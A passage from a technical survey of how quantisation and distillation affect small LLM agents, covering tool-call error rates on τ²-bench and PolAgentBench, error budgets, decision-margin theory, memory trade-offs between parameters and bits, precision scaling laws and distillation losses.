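| Telephone | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 54.2 | 50.7 | 19.26% | 23.05% |
| Telephone | Qwen-3.6-27B | 96.3 | 96.9 | 0.38% | 0.47% |
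| Telephone | Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | 98.2 | 96.3 | 0.04% | 0.26% |
| Telephone | Qwen-3.5-27B | 98.2 | 96.3 | 0.26% | 1.21% |
| Telephone | Qwen-3.5-9B | 91.6 | 95.2 | 0.61% | 0.43% |

None of the ten score changes is statistically significant. For seven of them, the data rule out a change of more than 7.5 points in either direction. The other three, all in Gemma models, are too uncertain to rule out a change that large.

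The error rate rose significantly in two cases, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.5-27B in the telephone domain. The increase occurred only between 8 and 4 bits. At 8 bits, 17.0% of Gemma-4-31B's calls were to tools outside its list, a slightly smaller share than at 16 bits.

All but one of these models have 26 to 35 billion parameters, well above the limit for a small model. The exception is Qwen-3.5-9B, whose error rate and score did not change significantly. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because it comes from one model in one domain, and that model made few of these errors to begin with.

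### What the error budget hides

τ²-bench has an error budget of ten, meaning that it ends a run after ten failed calls. At 4 bits, Gemma-4-31B made 3.64 failed calls per run in the telephone domain, up from 1.45 at 16 bits. The number of runs with at least five failures rose from 51 to 173. But after a failed call, the agent recovered in 55% of cases at both precisions, and most runs stayed within the budget.

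Jang and colleagues then recounted the successes in the same logs as if the benchmark had allowed fewer failed calls. The 16-bit version leads the 4-bit version by 1.3 points with ten failed calls allowed, 7.5 with five, and 16.7 with two. Lowering the limit from ten to two reduces the 16-bit version's score by 10 points and the 4-bit version's by 25. In the other nine comparisons, the gap grew by at most 0.2 points. This fits the idea that a generous error limit hides the damage from quantisation, though only one model was damaged much.

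The effect of extra errors depends heavily on how many failures end the run. Suppose an agent makes ten calls, and each fails independently with a probability of 0.2 at 16 bits and 0.4 at 4 bits. If three failures end the run, the probability of avoiding that is 0.68 at 16 bits and 0.17 at 4 bits, a gap of 51 percentage points. If ten failures end the run, the gap almost disappears, because even the 4-bit agent would fail all ten calls only about once in 9,500 runs.

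In practice, errors cluster. The 4-bit Gemma used up its budget in 46 of 456 runs (10%), far more often than it would have if its errors were independent. In one run, it made the same invalid call ten times in a row. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of a much larger model, GPT-4, as a coding agent. Overall, 90.5% of edits eventually succeeded, but the rate fell to 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of that difference.

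The clustering of errors also limits how much the budget can explain. The quantised agent used up its budget in 46 runs, all of which scored zero, while the 16-bit agent used up its budget in 5. Yet the overall score fell by only 1.3 points, so many of the extra errors probably occurred in runs that the agent would have failed anyway.

Whether the hidden errors matter depends on what the agent does. Calling a tool that does not exist wastes time but changes nothing, so a limit of two may be too strict for such errors. A valid call that cancels the wrong order can do real harm the first time, and it may not be counted as an error.

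Other benchmarks are stricter about errors. In PolAgentBench, a single call that the harness cannot read fails the task, even if the agent recovers and gives the right answer. Prejzner reports that 5 of Bielik-11B's 19 failures at 3 bits were caused only by such a call. Unquantised agents also make errors in runs that succeed. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 36.9% of successful research runs contained an error.

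### The same wrong tools, more often

In the telephone domain, the customer has a tool called `can_send_mms` that checks whether their phone can send picture messages. The agent should ask the customer to run it, but Gemma-4-31B often tried to call it directly. In one 4-bit run, the agent correctly found that the phone was on a slow 2G network and got the customer to fix it. The run still scored zero because the agent had called `can_send_mms` four times and then another of the customer's tools six times.

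Of the 24 tool names the model called wrongly, 23 belonged to real tools on the customer's side. Quantising to 4 bits raised the number of such calls from 649 to 1,646, but only 3 of the 1,646 named a tool that the 16-bit version had never called by mistake. Calls to `can_send_mms` rose from 148 to 484, and calls to `check_network_status` from 142 to 314.

Jang and colleagues conclude that quantisation amplifies failures the model already had instead of creating new ones. The evidence is good for this model and this type of error. The result is less surprising than it looks, though, because the customer has a limited set of tools and the 16-bit agent had already misused about 20 of them, so few other tool names could appear as new errors.

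"Amplifies" is also only partly accurate. The error rate rose by about 17.6 points both on tasks where the 16-bit version had made few of these errors and on tasks where it had made many. A model's original error rate doesn't predict the size of the increase either. Gemma-4-26B-A4B started at almost the same rate as Gemma-4-31B, but its increase was small and not significant. A very low rate at 16 bits is still a good sign before quantising a model, and a high one is a reason to test the 4-bit version more carefully.

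### A prompt that repairs errors

Jang and colleagues also tested a remedy with five of the models in the telephone domain, at all three precisions. The harness checks each call before running it. If the call names an unknown tool or has invalid arguments, the harness returns the error to the model and prompts it for a corrected call, up to three times.

With repair, the 4-bit Gemma-4-31B's share of calls to tools outside the list dropped from 38.3% to 2.9%, and no run used up its budget. Its score rose by 5.9 points to 71.3, higher than the 16-bit version's score without repair. None of the other fourteen combinations of model and precision changed significantly. The 4-bit Gemma-4-26B-A4B lost 4.2 points, so the repair may harm some models.

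If the tests on the fifteen combinations were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 23% of the time. But the gain occurred in the combination with the most errors to repair, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

The harness intercepts bad calls before the benchmark can count them, so the drop in failed calls is not evidence that the model improved. One run that Jang and colleagues print has no tool-name errors in the official count, but there are eight rejections in its log. A stricter harness could prevent these errors by letting the model choose only names on the list. Jang and colleagues suggest this but did not test it.

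### Close decisions

Why would rounding repeat old mistakes instead of producing random ones? Jang and colleagues point to token choices that were already close. Let the margin m be the model's score for the right token minus its score for the strongest wrong one. Rounding the weights changes these scores a little, so the margin becomes

new margin = m + η

where η is an error that is sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The choice changes only if η is large enough to reverse the sign of the margin. If η follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the probability of a change is

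P(change) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with a margin of 0.5σ changes 31% of the time, and one with a margin of 3σ about 0.1% of the time. When a close decision changes, the model picks the strongest competitor, which it probably also chose now and then before quantisation. This would explain why the same wrong tool names come up again.

Random changes from rounding do not fully explain why the errors doubled, because they go in both directions and should also make some wrong calls right. When a decision is exactly tied, rounding makes no difference on average, although Jang and colleagues expect it to do the most damage there. Errors increase overall only if the model gets more of its close decisions right than wrong. That is plausible for an agent that names a valid tool in four calls out of five, but checking it would require token probabilities,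 which the logs don't contain.

The 4-bit error rate was 1.3 to 2 times the 16-bit rate at every stage of a run. This is some evidence against one rival explanation, that a quantised model loses track of its instructions as the context grows. If that were the cause, the damage should be worst late in a run.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, measured margins directly in reward models, which score answers so that software can pick the better one. Their main models have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. After 4-bit quantisation, a 1-billion-parameter model changed 119 of its 2,985 decisions (4.0%), but 60 became wrong and 59 became right, so accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points. Across all the reward models and methods, 89 to 100% of the changes occurred where the margin was below 2σ.

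Smaller models had a larger share of these close decisions, with 24.9% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters compared with 7.0% in one with 8 billion. If tool choices follow the same pattern, quantising a very small agent to 4 bits could change many more of its calls than it did for the large models on τ²-bench.

The near-perfect balance of 60 to 59 is not a fluke of one model, since *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found the same pattern earlier. Wrong answers have smaller margins and change more often, but there are usually fewer of them, so the two effects roughly cancel. In many of Shewale and colleagues' other comparisons, however, clearly more decisions changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

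A steady shift could explain a one-sided increase better than random error could. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of a small model that makes decisions without generating text, rounding shifted the margins by a roughly constant amount at each bit width, from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits. But in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) found that compression lowers the margins of close decisions about as often as it raises them. Felicio averages over all kinds of tokens, however, which could hide a steady shift in one kind of decision, such as whether to call a tool or ask the customer.

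The formula also fits worse for models that resemble agents. Shewale and colleagues tested three ordinary language models as judges that choose between two answers. For Qwen2.5-3B with plain 4-bit rounding, the formula predicted that 23.6% of the decisions would change, but 37.6% did. Close decisions tend to change first, but some decisions with margins of 3 to 5σ changed too.

### Are 4 bits and 2 bits different kinds of damage?

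At 2 bits, models can also fail in ways that were uncommon before. Prejzner's 11B model mostly answered without calling a tool, while the 7B model's failures ran longer. In Hu's tests of Llama-3.1-8B, the 2-bit version still wrote well-formed calls in 102 of 120 runs, but usually repeated one call until the harness stopped it.

Close decisions alone can't easily explain these failures. Felicio examined 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, and compared each copy's choice of the next token with the original model's choice after the same text. At 4 bits and above, the number of changed choices mostly grew predictably with the size of the disturbance, as larger disturbances changed more of the close decisions. With plain rounding to 2 bits, 94 to 100% of the choices changed, almost regardless of how close they were.

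Tests of the models' internals also suggest two kinds of damage. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* examined facts that four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters lost after 4-bit GPTQ quantisation. Copying internal values from the 16-bit version into an early layer often restored the right answer, so the later layers must still have worked. Keeping the most sensitive weights at higher precision and strengthening the signal from one layer recovered 64 to 81% of the lost facts.

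The same repairs failed at 2 bits. Quantising only the first two layers of Llama-3.1-8B to 2 bits cut its accuracy from 100% to 42% on facts that the 4-bit model had kept, even though the remaining layers stayed at 16 bits. These tests cover factual recall, not tool use.

So, for a given model and method, 4 and 2 bits can be different regimes. The boundary is not at a fixed number of bits, however. AQLM kept function calling intact at 2 bits in the tests by Lei and colleagues, and very small models can break much earlier. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, applied plain rounding to Qwen3-0.6B and compared its multiple-choice answers with those of an 8-bit copy:

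| Qwen3-0.6B | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.5% | 49.8% | 36.8% | 24.6% |
| Answers that differ from the 8-bit copy | – | 15.8% | 50.6% | not given |

At 6 bits, accuracy is unchanged although almost one answer in six is different. At 3 bits, the model does no better than guessing on questions that mostly have four options. The 3-bit copy also diverged most on questions where the 8-bit copy gave one answer a high probability, the opposite of what we would expect if quantisation mainly changed close decisions. This suggests checking which decisions a quantised model changes. If only close ones change, a repair prompt may be enough, but if clear ones change too, the user needs a better quantisation method or more bits.

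### When the prompt and the scoring pick the winner

Hu tested recovery directly by making a tool fail once, but no precision recovered consistently better than the others, partly because of how the runs are selected and scored. The harness first runs each of the 20 tasks without a fault, then introduces faults only into the tasks that the agent passed.

With one of the five prompts, a list of terse commands, four ways of scoring Llama's runs give four different answers:

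| Scoring | 8-bit score minus 4-bit score |
|---|---|
| Each version on the tasks it passed without a fault | −17.5 points |
| Only the 9 tasks that both versions passed without a fault | 0 |
| All 20 tasks | +28.3 points |
| All 20 tasks, with strict format rules | −15.0 points |

The first comparison is misleading because it covers different tasks for each version. The 8-bit version passed 19 of the 20 tasks without a fault and then recovered 82.5% of the time. The 4-bit version passed only 10 but always recovered. Over all 20 tasks, that is about 78% for the 8-bit version and 50% for the 4-bit version, which is the 28-point lead in the third row.

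Enforcing the format rules reverses that lead, because the 8-bit version broke them far more often. It submitted an arithmetic expression instead of a plain number in 30 of its 38 successful runs, while the 4-bit version did so in 3 of its 20. A test should apply the same rules as the harness people will use.

For Qwen, the prompt mattered more than the scoring. Strict scoring left its large swings between prompts unchanged.

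Only the original prompt requires the agent to try several times before it declares a tool permanently unavailable. The 3-bit Llama often recovered with that prompt, but with one of the others it failed all 32 runs, and in 31 of them it reported the temporary fault as permanent. Hu did not test the instruction separately, so it may not be the cause. The 20 tasks also follow only two templates, so the exact differences matter less than the fact that they change direction.

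### Coding agents that change how they work

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) compares 16-bit coding agents with their 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions on OJBench, a set of competition programming problems. The agent writes a Python program, can test it with a tool that runs code, and revises it if necessary. The harness normally allows five tool calls. The comparison covers 115 easy and medium problems, three times each. Only one of the four models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, is small. The others have 14 to 32 billion parameters.

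No model lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. But the 7B model began to solve problems differently:

| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 345 attempts | 16 bits | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without running any code | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| Solved after running code at least once | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Total solved | 27 | 25 | 23 |

The AWQ version also solved eight problems that the 16-bit model solved without a tool, but it used the tool on all eight, so the change is not due to the quantised model solving different problems. This does not prove that its first programs were worse, because the agent may have tested a correct program before submitting it. The average number of tool calls barely changed, from 2.26 to 2.29. Still, removing the code-running tool to save time might lower the AWQ version's score far more than the 16-bit model's.

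Devstral-Small-2507, with 24 billion parameters, moved the other way. At 16 bits, 77% of its calls to the tool were already malformed. With GPTQ, the share of attempts with a valid call fell from 8.7% to 1.2%, yet the model solved 19 problems instead of 16. It also had fewer crashes but more wrong answers and timeouts.

Unlike on τ²-bench, quantisation here changed the agents' methods without clearly increasing their errors. The results also don't rule out a large loss of accuracy, although none was found. The 7B model solved only 7.8% of the problems at 16 bits, and the confidence interval for AWQ allows a loss of 3.2 percentage points, or about 40% of the problems it solved.

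### What an evaluation must log

Two average scores cannot show whether a model still succeeds at the same tasks. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the original and the quantised model both get 60% right, the share that both get right can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. An evaluation therefore has to keep the result of every task at each precision. In the telephone domain, a task-by-task comparison shows that the 4-bit Gemma-4-31B did worse on 33 tasks, better on 26 and the same on 55.

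For each call, the log should contain the model's raw text, the call that the harness ran, any error message and any repair. It should also record why the run ended. Other researchers can then recount the successes under a different error budget or stricter format rules, as Jang and colleagues and Hu did. They can also separate first errors from repeats, which matters because many of the 4-bit Gemma's 1,646 failed calls are repeats rather than separate decisions.

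The probabilities of the two most likely tokens would also be useful, at least where the model decides whether to call a tool and which one, because they would show directly whether quantisation changes only close decisions. Counting every changed token is less informative, since many changes may only affect the wording. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B's most likely next token changed at 1.9% of positions even at 5.7 bits per weight.

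The log should also record the exact prompt, quantisation method and harness settings, since each can change the conclusion. Measuring the noise requires repeated runs. When Jang and colleagues repeated one set of 456 runs, the average score moved by about 1.5 points. Attempts at the same task are not independent, so the statistical analysis should treat the task as the unit. The published results should give the rate of each type of failed call and the success rate under several error budgets, alongside the usual score. Benchmarks such as τ²-bench already collect the data for both measures.

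## With a fixed amount of memory, is it better to keep more parameters or more bits?

Five or 6 GB of memory can hold either a larger model at fewer bits per weight or a smaller one at more. The larger model is usually better down to about 4 bits, and sometimes at 3. At 2 bits, a model rounded in the ordinary way after training tends to do worse than a smaller one at 4. Two exceptions are long mathematical reasoning, which often benefits from 8 bits, and models that learned to work at low precision during training.

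### Two Polish models at equal file sizes

Prejzner tested Bielik-11B and its 7B child in the same six formats on PolAgentBench, which allows a direct comparison for tool use. The parent has 11.04 billion parameters and the child has 7.35 billion (Kinas, Ociepa and colleagues, 2026, *Bielik-Minitron-7B*). To fit in the same memory, the parent must use a third fewer bits per weight.

QuantFactory's *Bielik-11B-v2.3-Instruct-GGUF* lists file sizes for an earlier version of the 11B model, which has the same number of parameters. The 2-bit file is 4.16 GB, the 3-bit file is 5.4 GB, the 4-bit file is 6.72 GB and the 8-bit file is 11.9 GB. The first three average about 3.0, 3.9 and 4.9 bits per weight. TensorBlock's *Bielik-11B-v2.0-Instruct-GGUF* lists a 2-bit file of the same size as 3.878 GB because that page counts a gigabyte as 1.074 billion bytes.

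The sizes below for the 7B model are estimates, scaled down from the parent's file sizes in proportion to parameter count. Each score is the share of the 67 tasks that the model passed without the harness's repair step.

| Memory for the weights | Bielik-11B | Bielik-Minitron-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 to 4.5 GB | 0.045 (2 bits) | 0.507 (4 bits) |
| 5.3 to 5.4 GB | 0.716 (3 bits) | 0.522 (5 bits) |
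| About 7.9 GB | 0.746 (5 bits) | 0.448 (8 bits) |

At 5.4 GB, the 3-bit parent beats every version of the child, including the 8-bit file, which takes 2.5 GB more. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the 3-bit parent and the 8-bit child, for which Prejzner gives 95% intervals of 0.60 to 0.82 and 0.33 to 0.57. The 5-bit child's interval, 0.40 to 0.64, overlaps slightly with the parent's. With about 1 GB less memory, the order reverses. At that size, the parent has been compressed past the point where its tool use breaks, and the child has not.

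The KV cache slightly reduces the parent's advantage. Pruning removed 10 of the 50 layers but did not change the attention heads, so the parent's cache is 25% larger than the child's. With the parent's 8 KV heads and head size of 128, both from Mistral 7B, a full window of 8,192 tokens needs about 1.7 GB in the parent and 1.3 GB in the child. This brings the 3-bit parent to about 7.1 GB in total. The parent keeps its advantage because the 6-bit child needs 7.4 GB and passed only 0.463 of the tasks.

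Two models with files of the same size should also generate text at about the same speed. The time taken to read the prompt depends more on arithmetic, though, and a model with 11 billion parameters needs about 50% more of it than one with 7 billion. An agent that reads long tool results would therefore be noticeably slower with the 11-billion-parameter model.

This comparison covers only one pair of models, and the 7-billion-parameter model may be weak at these tasks because of how its developers shrank it, not because of its size. Prejzner suggests testing a Bielik model trained at that size from the start. Such a model could narrow the gap at 5.4 GB.

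### The same choice on ordinary benchmarks

A broader comparison from 2025 mostly favours more parameters too. In *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, Lee, Park and colleagues quantised 12 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and tested them on 13 datasets. The table shows Meta's small Llama models. The older datasets mainly cover knowledge, common sense and school maths. The newer ones are harder and include IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit.

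| Model | Nominal size | Older tests | Newer tests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, 4 bits (AWQ) | 4 GB | 67.4 | 20.9 | 48.0 |
| 3B, 8 bits (FP8) | 3 GB | 61.1 | 20.2 | 53.3 |
| 3B, 4 bits (AWQ) | 1.5 GB | 59.8 | 19.2 | 51.5 |
| 1B, 16 bits | 2 GB | 47.8 | 11.6 | 41.6 |
| 1B, 8 bits (FP8) | 1 GB | 47.7 | 11.8 | 43.2 |
| 1B, 4 bits (AWQ) | 0.5 GB | 42.1 | 8.8 | 31.2 |

The 4-bit 3B model beats the 16-bit 1B model by 12 points on the older tests, although its weights nominally take less memory. The choice between the 8B model at 4 bits and the 3B model at 8 bits is harder, because the 8B model leads by 6 points on the older tests but by less than a point on the newer ones, and it follows instructions less well.

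Lee and colleagues conclude that quantised models still struggle to follow instructions and avoid common falsehoods, even where they beat smaller models overall. Quantisation is only partly responsible. The 3B model already led the 8B model on IFEval at 16 bits, by 53.6 to 50.1, and 4-bit AWQ lowered the 8B model's score by only about two more points. Quantisation did reverse the order of the older Llama-2 models on IFEval, where the 13B version led the 7B version by 37.5 to 35.3 at 16 bits but fell to 33.3 with AWQ. On the test of common falsehoods, the 13B version was behind the 7B version even before quantisation.

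For an agent, the instruction-following score of the particular model may therefore matter more than a general rule about bits.

The sizes in the study are nominal, and those given for the 1B and 3B models quantised to 8 bits with SmoothQuant appear to be half what they should be. The study did not test tool use or any model below 4 bits.

### Memory for reasoning

With a fixed amount of memory, larger or more precise weights leave less room for the KV cache, which grows as the model reasons. *Not All Bits Are Equal* measures this trade-off with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters in about 1,700 configurations. The tests are AIME25, a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

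The software controls the length of the reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever a model tries to stop early and asking for the final answer at the token limit. Among small models, a larger one with a short reasoning budget beats a smaller one with a long budget. On AIME25, with 8-bit weights and about 2.6 GB of total memory, the 1.7B model with 6,000 tokens beat the 0.6B model with 18,000. At about 3.9 GB, the 4B model at 4 bits with 10,000 tokens beat the 1.7B model at 8 bits with 18,000. The larger model also finishes sooner in these cases because it generates fewer tokens, and the number of tokens determines most of the waiting time.

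Once the weights take more than about 4.2 GB, the size of the 4B model at 8 bits, extra memory is better used for longer reasoning until accuracy stops rising. Using memory for several parallel attempts and a majority vote worked well only for models above this size. Phones will usually run models below it, where extra memory is better used for weights.

On the science questions, 4-bit weights were usually the best use of memory, in line with Lee and colleagues' results, but this did not hold for the mathematics problems. On those, the 8B model at 8 bits (8.9 GB) consistently beat the 14B model at 4 bits (9.3 GB), and the 14B model at 8 bits (15.5 GB) beat the 32B model at 4 bits (18 GB).

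A chain of tool calls resembles a long calculation in that an early mistake can spoil the rest. But most agents write far fewer than 18,000 tokens between tool results, and each result gives the model fresh, correct numbers to work from. In PolAgentBench, the 7B model did not measurably improve with 8 bits instead of 4. The mathematics results also come from a single quantisation method, GPTQ, so a better method might make 4 bits competitive. Those results are a good reason to test an 8-bit model if an agent reasons at length, but they don't establish that it will perform better.

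### Fewer bits for the KV cache

Software has to quantise the KV cache while the model is running, because the keys and values do not exist before then. *Not All Bits Are Equal* rounds them in groups of 64 numbers and leaves the newest 128 tokens at full precision. For Qwen3-4B with 32,768 tokens, an 8-bit cache would take about 2.5 GB instead of 4.8 GB, and a 4-bit cache about 1.3 GB, including the scale factors. The 2.3 GB saved by going to 8 bits would be more than enough to raise the model's weights from 4 to 8 bits.

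The alternative is eviction, which deletes the entries for some tokens from the cache. The study used R-KV, which estimates which tokens are important and which are redundant, and keeps a fixed number of tokens. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the 4B model with 16-bit weights stayed close to its best accuracy on AIME25. A 4-bit cache lowered accuracy significantly in models this small. An 8-bit cache worked for the 1.7B model, but used considerably more memory than eviction for a similar score.

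Larger models tolerated a 4-bit cache better, and from about 8B upwards neither approach had a clear advantage. A 2-bit cache still seriously harmed performance at that size. The exact boundary is uncertain because the study puts it at an 8-bit 4B model in its summary but at an 8-bit 8B model in its detailed results.

Eviction may be riskier for agents than for mathematics. A long solution often repeats information, while an agent's context can contain an order number that appears only once, in a tool result from ten steps earlier. If the software deletes that number, the model has to call the tool again or invent one. Quantisation keeps an approximate record of every token, which may be safer even for a small model. The AIME25 results don't show whether this is true for agents, and Jang and colleagues kept the cache at 16 bits throughout their agent tests.

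### Scaling laws for precision

Researchers first studied the choice between parameters and bits in models that had already been trained. *The case for 4-bit precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2023) compared models by their total number of bits and found that, for a given total, 4 bits per weight almost always gave the best results on short tasks.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, extended the question to training. A scaling law predicts a model's loss, the average penalty for poor next-token predictions, from its size and the amount of training text. They added the number of bits by treating a low-precision model as if it had fewer parameters. If only the weights have low precision, the law is

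loss = A / N_eff^α + B / D^β + E

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, P the number of bits during training, and the other symbols constants fitted to experiments. Each further bit adds less to N_eff than the one before it.

For a fixed amount of memory and any positive γ, the formula favours more parameters and fewer bits, however low the precision, provided the model trains at that precision and the amount of text stays the same. For example, a model with 4 billion parameters at 8 bits has the same weight memory as one with 8 billion at 4 bits or 16 billion at 2 bits. With γ = 2.5, a value chosen here only for illustration, their effective numbers of parameters are 3.8, 6.4 and 8.8 billion.

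Training the 16-billion-parameter model still takes four times as many operations as training the 4-billion one. When Kumar and colleagues also counted training compute, the best precision was about 7 to 8 bits. Their more than 465 training runs only went up to 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens, a tiny amount of text by current standards.

Rounding after training follows a different rule, with an extra loss of

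δ = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

where C, a, b and c are further fitted constants. The damage grows with the amount of training text and shrinks with the number of parameters. This is bad news for small models, because developers now train them on enormous amounts of text to make up for their size. Liquid AI's LFM2.5-230M, for example, learned from 19 trillion tokens, or more than 80,000 per parameter. If the rule holds that far outside the range of the experiments, such a model should lose a lot when rounded.

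*ParetoQ* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2025) then compared models trained at 1 to 4 bits. At equal size, the models with 2 bits, 3 bits or three possible values per weight generally did better than those at 4 bits or 1 bit. The paper also found that a retrained model stays close to the original at 3 bits and above, while its internal representations change drastically at 2 bits and below. The drop in PolAgentBench occurs at the same boundary, which fits the idea that a 2-bit model has to learn a new solution rather than approximate the old one.

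These laws predict average loss, though, not whether an agent completes its task. Average loss counts every token equally, but a single wrong token can make a tool call fail. The AIME25 results show that the best choice for one kind of task can be a poor choice for another.

### How training gets through the rounding

Quantisation-aware training rounds the weights during training, so the model can learn to compensate for the rounding errors. Training relies on the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. But a slight change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere and the model would learn nothing from it.

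The usual solution is to keep two versions of each weight. The model computes its output with the rounded version, w_q, and the training software pretends that rounding had no effect when it passes the gradient back to the precise version, w:

∂loss/∂w ≈ ∂loss/∂w_q

Researchers call this the straight-through estimator. The equation is deliberately wrong, but it usually points the weight in a useful direction.

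In the 4-bit example from the section on rounding, the levels were 0.05 apart and the weight 0.11 became 0.10. If the gradient raises this weight by 0.01 at each training step, the precise weight is 0.12 after one step, which still rounds to 0.10. After the second step it is 0.13, which rounds to 0.15, so the model now uses 0.15. The precise weight accumulates small steps that would be lost if only the rounded weight were kept. After training, the developers discard the precise weights and ship only the rounded ones.

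Rounding saves memory only when the model is used, because during training the computer has to hold the precise weights and do extra work to round them. Developers can reduce this extra work by introducing the rounding late. *ParetoQ* recommends using normal precision for about the first 90% of the training budget and rounding for the last 10%.

### Apple's 2-bit model, BitNet and Needle 2

In a 2025 technical report, Apple described a model of about 3 billion parameters for its phones and computers. Apple used quantisation-aware training to reduce most of the weights to 2 bits, and used 4 bits for the vocabulary table and 8 bits for the KV cache. It then trained small additional matrices, called adapters, to recover some of the lost quality. The compressed model did about 4.6% worse than the uncompressed one on school maths in several languages and 1.5% better on a broad test of knowledge.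 These changes are small, whereas the finished models in PolAgentBench collapsed at this precision. Apps can let Apple's model call tools, but the published comparison does not measure how compression affected the calls.

Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T, also from 2025, uses low precision from the start of training. Each weight in its main layers is −1, 0 or 1, which takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. The model has about 2 billion parameters and learned from 4 trillion tokens. Microsoft compared it with Qwen2.5-1.5B on knowledge, school maths and instruction following:

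| Model | Memory without the vocabulary table | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 16 bits | 2.6 GB | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4 bits (GPTQ) | 0.7 GB | 52.2 |
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | 0.4 GB | 55.0 |

BitNet and the 4-bit Qwen need similar amounts of memory once their vocabulary tables are counted. At 16 bits, the tables add about 0.7 GB to BitNet and about 0.5 GB to Qwen, bringing both to a little over 1 GB. The comparison is therefore close to a fair test at equal memory, and BitNet, which has more parameters and fewer bits, scores almost 3 points higher. Differences in training data could account for some of the gap. Microsoft's tests also cover programming and conversation, but not tool calls.

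Cactus Compute's *Needle 2* is the only one of the three designed mainly for calling tools. It has 45 million parameters, and the whole program is a 14 MB file that uses 28 MB of memory during a session. Cactus trained it at low precision throughout, including the KV cache, on 115 billion tokens of general text and another 38 billion for its final tasks. Cactus says that small models break when quantised after training, and that its method loses nothing on the company's own tests.

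Needle's main published result is on Mobile-Actions, a set of 961 requests for actions on a phone. A response counts as correct only if it contains exactly the expected calls in the right order. Cactus reports that Needle does better than Google's FunctionGemma 270M, LFM2.5-230M and Apple's model on some of its benchmarks and worse on others. Cactus describes these rivals as 16-bit models, which does not match Apple's description of its 2025 model.

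Low-precision training is only one possible reason for the result. A grammar restricts each token to text that fits the declared tools, which prevents many of the malformed calls that the Bielik models made. The software also searches for relevant tools before the model chooses one. The score measures the model, grammar and search together, and a larger model might benefit from the same grammar and search.

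Chaining calls, where one call uses the result of another, is also different from writing several calls in the right order. The model can write both calls at once for "turn on the torch and open the map", but in the Helsinki task it has to read the forecast before it knows which temperature to convert. Cactus demonstrates chained requests, but an exact match with a fixed list of calls cannot measure how reliably the model uses one result in the next call.

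Longer chains could be difficult for Needle's design. To keep the cache small, its attention always covers the system instructions and tool descriptions but otherwise only the latest 256 tokens, so a long tool result could push an earlier one out of range. Some information can still pass forward from layer to layer, but an exact order number may be lost.

Training can therefore move the limit from the 3 or 4 bits that most finished models need to about 2, at least for knowledge, simple maths and direct requests to a device. Such training is not always necessary, since AQLM kept single function calls working at 2 bits in a finished 35-billion-parameter model. None of the results for these three models shows how often they complete a chained task, in which each call depends on the last result, or how well they recover from a failed call. The most useful experiment would compare a 2-bit model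 trained this way with a smaller 4-bit model on the same chained tasks, giving each the same total memory for weights and cache. Until someone does that, a larger model at 4 bits is the safer use of the memory for an agent, with a 3-bit file as the alternative to test.

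## What does a small model learn from a larger teacher, and what does it miss?

A small model learns a teacher's format and routine tool choices, often from a few thousand examples. It learns less about recovering from mistakes, partly because a good teacher seldom makes the mistakes the student will make. In newer methods, the student acts and the teacher corrects it. These methods usually work better, but training on one kind of task can badly damage the student's behaviour on another.

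### Four losses

Every form of distillation adjusts the student's weights to lower a loss, but the forms differ in what the student copies and which model generates the training text.

The first method matches probabilities. At every position in a text, the student tries to give each possible next token the same probability as the teacher does. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

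D(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ p_T(v) × ln(p_T(v) / p_S(v))

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, and the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. The loss is the average of D over all positions. The student learns more from this than from the correct token alone, because it also sees which alternatives the teacher considered. But the training software needs the teacher's probabilities, and an online service that returns only text doesn't supply them.

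Text is enough for the second method, which imitates written reasoning. The teacher solves a problem x step by step, and the student learns to predict each token yₙ of that solution:

loss = − Σ ln p_S(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The third method extends this to whole trajectories. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, split each turn t into a thought rₜ, an action aₜ and a tool result. The student learns to predict only the first two:

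loss = − Σ ln p_S(rₜ, aₜ | x, all earlier turns)

Training keeps the tool results in the context but excludes them from the loss, since an agent doesn't need to predict what a search engine will return.

In on-policy distillation, the fourth method, the student carries out the task itself. The teacher then reads the student's run and gives its own probabilities at every token:

loss = Σ D(p_S ‖ p_T), averaged over the student's own runs

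Here the two models have usually swapped places inside D, which changes what the loss rewards. Suppose two tools, A and B, would both work and a third, C, would not:

| | A | B | C | D(p_T ‖ p_S) | D(p_S ‖ p_T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49% | 49% | 2% | – | – |
| Student that settles on one tool | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1.24 | 0.58 |
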